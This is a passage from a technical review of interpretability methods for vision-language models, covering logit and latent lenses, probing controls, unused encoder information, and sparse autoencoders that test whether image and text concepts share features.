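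The logit lens uses the matrix at the other end of the model, which normally turns the last layer's activation into scores for the next token. The lens applies that matrix early, to an activation from any layer. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the result as a probability for each vocabulary entry $v_j$:

$$p\big(v_j \mid h_i^{(\ell)}\big) = \frac{\exp\big(u_j \cdot h_i^{(\ell)}\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(u_k \cdot h_i^{(\ell)}\big)}$$

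where $u_j$ is the matrix row for that entry. Roughly speaking, this is what the model would predict next if the remaining layers did nothing. The same calculation works on audio tokens.

Krojer and colleagues introduced LatentLens, which compares visual tokens with words in sentences. It runs a large collection of sentences through the same language model and stores the activations of the words at several layers. For example, it might store the activation of "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", which reflects the tower and the gold as well as the clocks. LatentLens then finds the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to the visual token's activation and returns each word with its sentence. The match can come from any stored layer, so a visual token at layer 2 can match a word at layer 16.

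### A small example

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and a patch showing a lighthouse had the activation $h = (2, 2, 1)$, with length 3.

| Reference | Vector | Length | Dot product with $h$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lighthouse" | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 8 | 0.89 |
| "the" | (6, 0, 8) | 10 | 20 | 0.67 |
| "sea" | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 4 | 0.44 |

Cosine similarity puts "lighthouse" first. The dot product puts "the" first, only because its vector is long.

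The length of the activation also affects the scores. Doubling $h$ would double every dot product. The order of the words for this patch would stay the same, but the patch would seem to match "lighthouse" twice as strongly compared with its neighbours. Attention sinks, tokens that draw much attention without passing on useful information, cause this problem in practice because their activations are often very long. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that these tokens often badly distort maps of logit-lens scores across an image, and uses the angle between the vectors instead of the dot product.

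Real similarities are lower than those in the example. For one patch in a model built from the language model OLMo-7B and a CLIP encoder, the best match was "building" in "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof", with a cosine similarity of 0.415. OLMo's activations have 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ of zero, so 0.415 is very high by comparison. This comparison makes the match look a little closer than it is, because unrelated activations, unlike random directions, often have a component in common.

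### How many tokens a lens can read

Krojer and colleagues tested the three lenses on 15 models. They built nine by joining each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) to each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the projector, on about 96,000 examples with detailed captions averaging 167 words. The other six were finished models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, from the Molmo, LLaVA and Qwen families.

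The sentences came from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described regions of photographs. It supplied 2.99 million short phrases, such as "the door of a pickup truck". Krojer and colleagues stored activations from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer. The stored activations took up about 26 GB for each language model.

GPT-5 acted as the judge. For each of 100 patches, it received the five words that the lens returned and the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. The token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, described a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the image. To check for bias in GPT-5's judgments, the researchers also labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with them in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is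 perfect, was 0.68.

| Lens | References | Score | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | vocabulary at the input | cosine | 32% |
| Logit lens | vocabulary at the output | dot product | 24% |
| LatentLens | words in sentences | cosine | 68% |

These are averages over all 15 models and all layers studied. The activations were the same in each case and only the references and scores changed, so limitations of the older lenses had made much of the content look unreadable.

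One reason the logit lens scores low is that its references are used to predict the next token. Krojer and colleagues gave a model an image containing the printed word "couch". At that position LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are plausible continuations of the word. The logit lens did much better near the output than in early layers. Near the output it could read 60–80% of tokens in the OLMo models, but in early layers it read less than 25% in every model they built. The tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer, lowered the score in three of the four models they tried.

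LatentLens had a similar flaw. It initially read only 33–35% of tokens in two of the larger finished models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, which might have suggested that bigger models are harder to read. In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to "hub neighbours", a few text activations that were the nearest match for most visual tokens whatever the image showed. They corrected for this by rescaling each dimension $m$ of the activations,

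$$z_m = \frac{h_m - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

with separate means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ for visual tokens and text. This removes whatever all visual tokens have in common. Readability then stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers, in both of these models and in a smaller one with the same problem. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes a comparable effect with the logit lens. In late layers it read image patches as commas, "a" and "in", but after the removal of a component common to text, it gave words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

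The 68% figure comes from a lenient test. Any of five words can match, and the words can be very general. The most frequent concrete matches were "black", "white" and "gray", and the most frequent abstract one was "foreground". A model with a barely trained projector scored about 12%, so generous judging can't explain most of the result. But another model, trained to answer only "top" or "bottom", still scored about 38% because of a few generic words such as "background" and "outside".

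A stricter test gives a much lower percentage. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo et al., 2024) counted a visual token only if the logit lens gave the correct name of the object's class. In the best layer of Qwen2-VL-2B, 6.5% of tokens passed. A token read as "wing" in a picture of an aeroplane would presumably fail this test but pass the one by Krojer and colleagues, so the two percentages measure different things.

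### Why early visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the language model most resemble text from its middle layers rather than text at the input, even though the projector is meant to produce vectors that fit at the input. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo-7B and SigLIP, most of the closest matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16 no matter which layer the visual token was in.

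This is probably because a word enters the model without any context. The input vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money, and the model needs several layers of attention to work out which meaning applies. An image patch has already been through the encoder's attention layers, so its vector reflects the rest of the picture from the start. That would explain why it resembles words that the model has already placed in context, and why the embedding lens, which uses words without context, does poorly.

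Krojer and colleagues supported this explanation by measuring how much each token changes inside the language model. When the language model was frozen, a text token's cosine similarity to its own input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. For visual tokens, it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, so the frozen model seems to change them fairly little.

All six finished models also showed the leap, but it was smaller in Qwen2-VL-7B, the one the researchers examined most closely. Its developers had also trained the language model on images. Visual tokens at the input matched text from layer 4, and from the next layer on, they mostly matched text from their own layer. They also changed far more as they passed through the model, with similarity to the input falling from 0.96 to 0.10. Training the language model on images apparently teaches it to process visual tokens more actively,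 so findings from frozen models may not apply to models trained this way.

Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few unusually large dimensions could have produced the leap and found no systematic evidence that they did. Hub neighbours could also affect which layer gives the closest match, but the published correction covers only readability, not the leap.

### An encoder trained without text

DINOv2 learned from images alone, so it can be used to test whether visual tokens are readable only when the encoder was trained with language. Its tokens were about as readable as those from CLIP and SigLIP. When the encoders were joined to LLaMA3-8B, 77.4% of DINOv2's tokens were readable with LatentLens, compared with 62.3% of SigLIP's.

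DINOv2's captions were much worse than SigLIP's, scoring 4.46 out of 10 against 6.95 with the same language model. This is compatible with the readability results because the readability score doesn't register the loss of details that a good caption needs. A token that matches "white" and "fur" counts as readable, but a good caption has to say whether the animal is a dog or a goat, and how many there are.

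This result is evidence against the claim that a network trained without human labels must develop internal categories that people can't recognize. It is weaker evidence about a model trained with no language at all, because the projector learned from detailed captions. Krojer and colleagues tested the effect of that caption training with OLMo-7B and CLIP. When they trained the projector on identifying whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, instead of on writing captions, the share of readable tokens fell by 34 percentage points and none of the nearest words stayed the same. CLIP's encoder had already learned from 400 million captions, but that wasn't enough to keep the tokens readable.

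Language in the projector's training data seems to matter more than language in the encoder's, but the projector needed surprisingly little of it. Training on only the first sentence of each caption lowered readability by 2.5 points, and replacing the three-layer projector with a single matrix lowered it by 0.2.

The experiment also doesn't cover the later replacements for human labels, such as answers written by other models and automatic graders in reinforcement learning. Qwen2-VL-7B went through several training stages and remained fairly readable, but it differs from the nine simpler models in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one stage.

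### Probes and their controls

A lens can find only what its references describe. To look for something else, such as the angle of a surface, a researcher can train a probe, which learns its own reference vector from labelled examples. For a yes-or-no property, the simplest probe computes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability of "yes". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ while the model itself stays frozen. A probe that does well on new images may have picked up the property itself or something that goes with it.

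High accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a probe can learn a good deal by itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which probes extracted significant information even from random features. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure the problem in text models. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. They then defined

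$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a probe scores 92% on the real task and 88% on the random labels. Its selectivity is only 4 points, and it may have achieved most of its score by memorizing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats such a result as inconclusive. If the probe instead scored 55% on the random labels, its selectivity would be 37 points and the evidence would be much better. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, like the one above, were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

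This control is difficult to apply to images. Belinkov notes that it suits properties of individual words but that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences. Photographs have the same problem, because a patch of a photograph, unlike a word, almost never recurs exactly.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses a different control for its probes of 14 frozen encoders. The researchers retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and compared its real score with the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. This shows whether a probe did better than chance, but it measures memorization less directly. They warn that a score near the shuffled level doesn't prove the information is absent. Their probes used features averaged over the image, which could blur a detail that occupies only a few patches.

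*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cautions that differences in what probes can decode from one layer to the next don't measure how much information was lost. If a linear probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the later layer may have discarded the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Information that the language model fails to use

Probes and similar methods have shown that multimodal models' encoders often hold information that the models' answers don't reflect. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing models on six tasks that need careful looking but little knowledge. Each model pairs a different frozen encoder with the language model Vicuna. In one task, a picture has a dot on an animal's left leg, and a second picture of a different animal has four lettered dots. The model must choose the dot on the matching leg.

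To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector at the first dot with its vectors at the four lettered dots and chose the one with the highest cosine similarity. This method is much like a lens, except that the references come from another image. Five of the six tasks needed no training on the encoder side, so memorization by a probe can't explain those results. The depth task, choosing the nearer of two objects, required a trained readout.

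The results with DINOv2, in percent correct, were as follows.

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Choosing the nearer object | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
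| Finding the odd object out in 3D | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On two tasks the full model did worse with the picture than with a blank image. The other encoders showed broadly the same pattern. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was never the best, so ranking the encoders only by the full models' answers would have given the wrong order.

Fu and colleagues then looked for the point of failure. They repeated the vector comparisons inside the projector and the language model. Accuracy mostly held up, with some sharp drops in the final layer, so the information survived most of the way through. Learned additions to the prompt helped only slightly. Fine-tuning the language model helped more on most tasks than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector, and it also made the model less likely to favour certain answer letters regardless of the picture.

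The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because the researchers gave its test the exact positions of the dots and the right method, whereas the full model had to find the dots, read their letters and work out what to compare. Those extra steps may explain some of the gap. Fine-tuning may also have taught the language model a new skill rather than helped it use one it already had. Still, the information was there in an accessible form and the model didn't use it.

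In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how common this is. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. Their probe starts from the logit lens. For a yellow car, it checks how far "yellow" ranks above the other colours at the patches showing the car, and combines the results from all layers. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still found evidence for both the object and the right answer in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen.

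The probe can be wrong, so the researchers also derived a lower bound. Let $q$ be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and $q_-$ the same share after they add noise to the object. They assume that when evidence is truly missing, the probe reports none at least as often as it does on the noisy images. If $\mu$ is the true share of errors with unused evidence, then

$$q \ge q_-(1 - \mu), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{q}{q_-}$$

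For LLaVA, $q$ is 15.6% and the resulting bound is 77.5%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. The assumption could fail if the probe relies on associations, such as yellow with bananas, that noise destroys along with the real evidence.

Veikherman and colleagues also tested the diagnosis by increasing the attention from the text to the patches showing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but three-quarters of the errors with apparent evidence remained, so either attention was only part of the problem or the probe overestimated how often the evidence was present.

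Other studies support this. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, made models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families more accurate, without retraining them, by highlighting the image regions their deep layers attended to. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that probes could recover the slant of textured surfaces from the vision modules of four models that judged slant poorly. One was Chameleon, which learned from images and text together, so the problem doesn't seem limited to models with a separately pretrained encoder.

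### A readable word may not be the one the model uses

A lens always returns its nearest references, even when none of them fits. If a corpus has no phrase about lighthouses, the best match might be "tower", and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish lighthouses from towers. Krojer and colleagues warn that Visual Genome covers scientific images and non-Western settings poorly. Between 45% and 50% of the nearest words were nouns, which may reflect how people describe photographs as much as what visual tokens contain.

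The corpus's coverage matters more than its size. With 1% of the stored activations, LatentLens could still interpret 67% of tokens in three test models, compared with 72% for the full set. The exact wording of the best match is less stable. When the researchers had GPT-4o write new phrases for 20 tokens and kept those with the highest similarity, the best-matching word changed for seven of them. For example, "the placard shows assorted meats" replaced "The sign reads dried beef king".

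Even with a fixed corpus, the words depend partly on chance. When Krojer and colleagues retrained one projector with a different random seed, the share of readable tokens barely changed, but on average only 2.5 of each token's five nearest words stayed the same. A single word from a lens is therefore better treated as a rough indication of the content than as a translation.

None of this shows that the model uses the information the lens reveals, as Krojer and colleagues acknowledge. They tried deleting either the readable or the unreadable tokens to compare the effect on captions, but some models behaved strangely and they judged the results too preliminary to publish. In a related test, Neo and colleagues found that removing an average of about 33 visual tokens at and around an object reduced the model's ability to identify it more than removing 40 tokens chosen at random or by a standard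 attribution method.

That result shows that the model needs the tokens where the object is. Deleting a token removes the colour, the shape and everything else it encodes, so the result doesn't show that the model needs the particular property identified with the lens.

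## Finding features and testing whether images and text share them

To find out which property of a visual token a model needs, researchers first have to split the token's activation into features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one concept. The activation for a patch showing a striped lighthouse might be a weighted sum of the features for "tower", "stripes", "red" and "sky". The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that activations are roughly sums of this kind.

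A model can have far more features than its activations have numbers. In 1,000 dimensions, only 1,000 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly so. Features along these directions interfere little as long as few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. It would explain why a single number in an activation often rises for unrelated things, such as cellphones and rulers.

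A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to recover the feature directions. Researchers can use it to test whether a multimodal model has one dog feature that is active for both the photograph and the word, or a separate feature for each.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP's image encoder. An SAE takes an activation $h$, turns it into a list $z$ of feature strengths, usually much longer than $h$, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

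$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b$$

Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative strengths with zero. The model under study stays frozen, and the SAE needs no labels. In its simplest form, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

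The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, which penalizes using many features at once. Without it, the SAE could spread every activation over all its features, and none of them would need to match a recognizable concept. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

This penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that should be active. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, point out that TopK SAEs avoid this problem. These SAEs need no penalty because they keep only the $K$ largest strengths and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so a busy picture can use more features than a plain one.

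Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct each activation several times, using a larger part of the dictionary each time. Pach and colleagues used the first 6.25% of the features, then the first 18.75%, the first 43.75% and finally all of them. The earliest features have to give a rough reconstruction on their own, which pushes them towards broad concepts and leaves the details to later features.

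### Whether a feature has one meaning

To compare SAEs, Pach and colleagues measured how similar the images are that activate a feature. Let $\tilde{a}_n$ be the feature's strength on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$ in a separate encoder, DINOv2. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

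$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

The published formula divides by the number of pairs, but the intended divisor is almost certainly the total weight. If the formula divided by the number of pairs, a feature that responds to few images could never score near 1, and many such features do.

The researchers checked the score against human judgment in 1,000 questions answered by 71 people. Each question showed the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two features and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

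They then trained SAEs of different sizes on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. These are the highest scores at the encoder's output. "×4" means the SAE has four times as many features as the activation has numbers.

| SAE type | No SAE | ×1 | ×4 | ×16 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

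Even an SAE with no extra features scored far higher than the original activation values, so sparsity alone seems to separate concepts. About 90% of the features in the ×1 Matryoshka SAE scored higher than those values.

The comparison probably overstates the SAEs' advantage. The table gives only the best feature, and a dictionary 64 times as large has many more chances of containing a near-perfect one. The original numbers are also rarely zero, so an ordinary image still has a middling weight after rescaling. Suppose one of these numbers peaks on 50 photographs of koalas and has a weight of 0.5 on 9,950 other images. If the koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.01, the score is only about 0.01. The human study doesn't settle this, because participants saw only the images with the strongest activations.

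### Choosing the layer, size, sparsity and data

Pach and colleagues found high-scoring features at all four layers they tried and at the output. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) used layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B because earlier work had found the most readable visual features there. This is a sensible choice for a demonstration, but the share of readable features may be lower in other layers. An SAE describes only one layer, and linking features across layers requires a related network called a transcoder.

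A dictionary that is too small forces concepts to share features, and a very large one may split a concept into many narrow variants. In Pach and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs, scores across the whole dictionary rose up to a size of ×4 and then fell. The largest dictionaries had a greater number of good features but also a larger proportion of poor ones.

Sparsity involves a similar compromise. Features were most focused when only one was active per activation, but the SAE then reproduced only 31.3% of the variance in the activations. With 50 active features, it reproduced 74.9%. The researchers chose 20, which gave 66.8% and left about a third of the variance unexplained. Explanations built from these features omit that third, which may include information the model uses.

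The values an SAE's features start from also affect the results of training. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes starting each feature from a noisy copy of a real activation instead of from random numbers. In an SAE with 524,000 features, trained on a pretrained-only version of Claude Haiku 4.5, this cut the number of active features by about 17% and the reconstruction error by about 4%.

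An SAE's training data limits what it can show about shared concepts. Pach and colleagues used only photographs, so their features can't show whether CLIP represents the word "koala" the same way it represents a photograph of one. If an SAE trains on both images and text, its features also depend on the proportion of each. LLaVA-NeXT turns one photograph into at least 576 visual tokens, while a short question and answer may add only a few dozen text tokens. Unless researchers rebalance the data, most of the reconstruction error will come from images, so the dictionary will mostly be fitted to them. The same method works on activations from sound, where the balance between modalities raises the same problem.

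### Naming a feature and testing the name

An SAE produces numbered directions, and researchers usually name them by looking at the inputs that activate them most. Lanza and colleagues automated this for the first 5,000 of the 131,072 features in their SAE. For each feature, they found the five images that activated it most strongly on average across all patches. They blacked out the patches that didn't activate the feature and asked a larger model, LLaVA-72B, what the remaining parts had in common. For text, they put brackets around the activating words and asked the same question.

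They also gave the larger model each image's question and answer. A patch of red is hard to name by itself, but a question about a fire engine narrows the possibilities. They checked the names by using CLIP to compare each one with the images it was based on. The right name ranked first in 45% of cases and in the top five in 79%. An earlier method that gave the model only the masked images reached 15% and 31%. But the earlier method named 1,391 visual features and the new one only 470, so part of the improvement may come from skipping the harder features.

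For text features, a separate language model used each feature's name to predict which sentences would activate it. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and 0.81 for SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, both text-only models. Multimodal training doesn't seem to have made text features harder to describe, at least in this layer, but the comparison is rough because the models and their SAEs differ in other ways.

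A name based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be wrong for weaker activations. For example, a feature named "lighthouse" may also respond moderately to every white tower, but the top five images wouldn't show this.

Steering tests whether a feature affects the output as its name suggests. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE after the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B and set one feature $k$ to a fixed value at every visual token $i$, leaving the others unchanged:

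$$\hat{z}_{i,j} = \begin{cases}\alpha & j = k\\ z_{i,j} & j \neq k\end{cases}$$

The researchers gave the model a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the "pencil" feature, the poem mentioned more attributes of pencils, until it was only about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. They also lowered the "knife" feature while the model described a picture of a cutting board, knives and strawberries. The model first described the knives as wooden utensils, then left them out. It still described the board and the strawberries correctly.

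For a broader test, they set 1,000 features to 100, one at a time, and asked the model to describe an image in one word. They then measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the images that activate the feature most strongly. Steering raised the similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. This increase is about half the gap between random pairs of images and class names, which average 0.185, and correct pairs, which average 0.283. Steering clearly has an effect, but many of the answers must have matched the feature poorly.

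Such effects may also depend on unusually strong interventions. Lanza and colleagues, for example, set features to 60, nearly 20 times their average strength.

### A dog seen and a dog named

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reported that some neurons in CLIP respond to one concept in several forms. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". These neurons are in CLIP's image encoder, which received the word as a picture. They are evidence that very different images, including images of writing, can share a concept inside the model, but they don't show that images and text tokens do.

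Evidence of separation came a year later. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, credit Liang and colleagues (2022) with describing the modality gap. In models like CLIP, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate cones, even though training is supposed to bring matching pairs together. A flat boundary can separate the two groups perfectly. Part of the gap is a difference between the averages,

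$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{image}} - \mu_{\text{text}}$$

The contrastive loss allows such a gap. If an offset adds the same amount $c$ to the similarity of every image-caption pair, every exponential in the loss is multiplied by the same factor $e^{c/\tau}$, which cancels. Removing the offset therefore wouldn't lower the loss. Researchers have tried moving the two averages together after training, but Dhimoïla and colleagues report that such corrections usually made cross-modal performance worse. The two groups also stayed distinguishable, so the gap is more than a constant offset.

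Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that separately trained models, even of different modalities, converge on similar representations because they learn about the same world. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later evidence. Some studies found structural similarities between image and language encoders that were trained separately, or recovered coarse matches between images and text without paired examples. But the similarity is less stable for fine distinctions and for realistic data, where many captions fit one image.

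Shen and colleagues also found mixed evidence when they connected a frozen DINOv2 to a frozen language model, Vicuna. They scored each type of connection using CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. A rotation, which preserves all the distances and angles between image vectors, scored 0.35, a learned linear projection 0.29 and a learned two-layer network 0.47. The rotation could hardly have scored this well if the two models' vector spaces had nothing in common, but the two-layer network's higher score suggests that they don't match exactly.

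Even if the hypothesis is right, images of dogs and the word "dog" need not share a feature. The hypothesis is about relations between concepts, such as dogs being closer to wolves than to boats in both spaces. Rotating all the image vectors together would preserve these relations but change the concepts' directions. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such a rotation in a method that describes images with text concepts. The method multiplies the text vectors by a learned matrix $Q$ with $QQ^{\top} = I$, which turns them all together to fit the images while keeping the angles between them.

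### When two directions become one feature

An example shows how an SAE treats a concept with two directions. Suppose "dog" has the direction $\phi = (1, 0)$ in image vectors and $\psi = (0.5, 0.87)$ in text vectors. Both have length 1 and they are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity $\rho$ is 0.5.

An SAE can rebuild both vectors exactly by using one feature for each direction. If it uses a single feature for both, the best direction is halfway between them, $w = (0.87, 0.5)$. The image vector has a strength of 0.87 along $w$, so the SAE rebuilds it as $(0.75, 0.43)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The squared error is $0.25^2 + 0.43^2 \approx 0.25$, and the text vector has the same error. In general, the error for each vector is $(1-\rho)/2$. Training an SAE only to rebuild activations therefore favors learning two features whenever the directions differ.

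Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. For $n$ rarely active concepts and an SAE with at least $2n$ features, reconstruction error is, to a first approximation, lowest when each image direction and each text direction has its own feature.

A smaller dictionary forces some directions to share a feature, but these may not be the image and text directions for the same concept. Suppose the image directions for "dog" and "wolf" have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If they are equally common, merging them adds a total error of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, while merging the image and text directions for "dog" adds 0.5, so the SAE would merge the image directions for "dog" and "wolf" first.

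Researchers can also add a term that rewards the SAE for giving matching images and captions similar feature strengths. Dhimoïla and colleagues use such a term. For a single concept, Lee and colleagues show that one shared feature becomes the best solution once the weight of the term exceeds

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

In the example, two separate features have no reconstruction error, but their strengths never overlap, so their reward is zero. One shared feature has a total error of 0.5, and its reward is $0.87 \times 0.87 = 0.75$ times the weight. The shared feature is better when the weight exceeds $0.5/0.75 \approx 0.67$.

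| Cosine similarity of the two directions | Error per vector with one feature | Weight at which one feature wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.64 |

The number of "dog" features therefore depends on how the researcher trains the SAE, even when the model and the two directions are the same. A count of shared features reflects both the model and that training choice.

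### Measurements on paired encoders

To measure how far apart the directions are, Lee and colleagues trained separate SAEs on image vectors and text vectors from CLIP and three similar models. They treated an image feature and a text feature as a likely match if both tended to be active on the same image-caption pairs. Even in feature pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, the two directions were typically far apart.

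Features could be active together without having the same meaning, so the researchers ran a second test with 65 object categories that people had labelled. For each category, the researchers found the image feature and the text feature that best distinguished it. The average cosine distance between the two features was 0.511 (a similarity of about 0.49). Some of this distance could come from randomness in SAE training, but features from two SAEs trained independently on the same modality were closer together.

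Dhimoïla and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about shared features. They start from the assumption that a shared concept should have the same energy, or average squared strength, in both modalities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\big[z_k^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

They trained SAEs on six paired encoders, with and without a term that favours similar strengths for matching pairs. On artificial data with known features, the term raised the accuracy of the recovered usage patterns from 0.29 to 0.52 when concepts had identical directions in both modalities. When the directions differed, both versions reached about 0.82, so the term didn't appear to create false shared features.

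In the real models, most features were active for both images and text, with moderate energy. A few features with very high energy were active for only one modality and accounted for much of the gap. When the researchers removed all the single-modality features, the gap nearly closed. In five of the six models, recall when matching images with text changed by about 0.02 or less, which is good evidence that matching depends mostly on shared features. In the smallest CLIP model, recall fell by 0.125.

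The paper's claim that shared features account for all of the alignment is too strong. Its own measure is the ratio of alignment from shared features to alignment from single-modality features. For SigLIP 2, this ratio is about 1.5 to 1, which would leave around 40% of the alignment to single-modality features. The paper also says that the added term raised the ratio more than tenfold across models, but it did so only in the smallest CLIP model. In the other five models, the ratio rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

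Lee and colleagues tested the same term on CLIP and found no benefit. They matched images with captions in the standard MS-COCO dataset, using each SAE's feature strengths rather than its rebuilt vectors.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| One SAE with Dhimoïla and colleagues' term | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% |
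| One SAE with a group-sparsity term | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| Separate SAEs, features unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate SAEs, features matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% |

Matching the features afterwards changes their order but not their directions, so the large improvement supports the idea that CLIP has corresponding features that point in different directions. Training with the group-sparsity term gave slightly better image classification than separate SAEs (26.6% against 25.1%). Dhimoïla and colleagues instead ran their matching test on the rebuilt vectors, with a different kind of SAE and different training data, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

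Both could even be describing the same geometry. Suppose every dog photograph contains a shared direction $d$ plus an equally strong direction $u$ for visual details that usually come with dogs, such as fur and grass. The text vector contains $d$ plus a direction $t$ for typical phrasing. If $d$, $u$ and $t$ are at right angles and have length 1, then

$$\phi = \frac{d+u}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \psi = \frac{d+t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \phi \cdot \psi = \frac{1}{2}$$

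This is almost exactly the similarity that Lee and colleagues measured, even though the model has a fully shared component for dogs. Separate SAEs would find two directions, $\phi$ and $\psi$. An SAE trained to encourage sharing could find one shared feature, $d$, and two single-modality features, $u$ and $t$. Sparsity favours the two-direction answer because it needs one active feature per vector instead of two. To test which account is right, researchers could remove the single-modality directions from $\phi$ and $\psi$ and measure the remaining angle. If it falls to nearly zero, the model has one concept, combined with a different direction in each modality.

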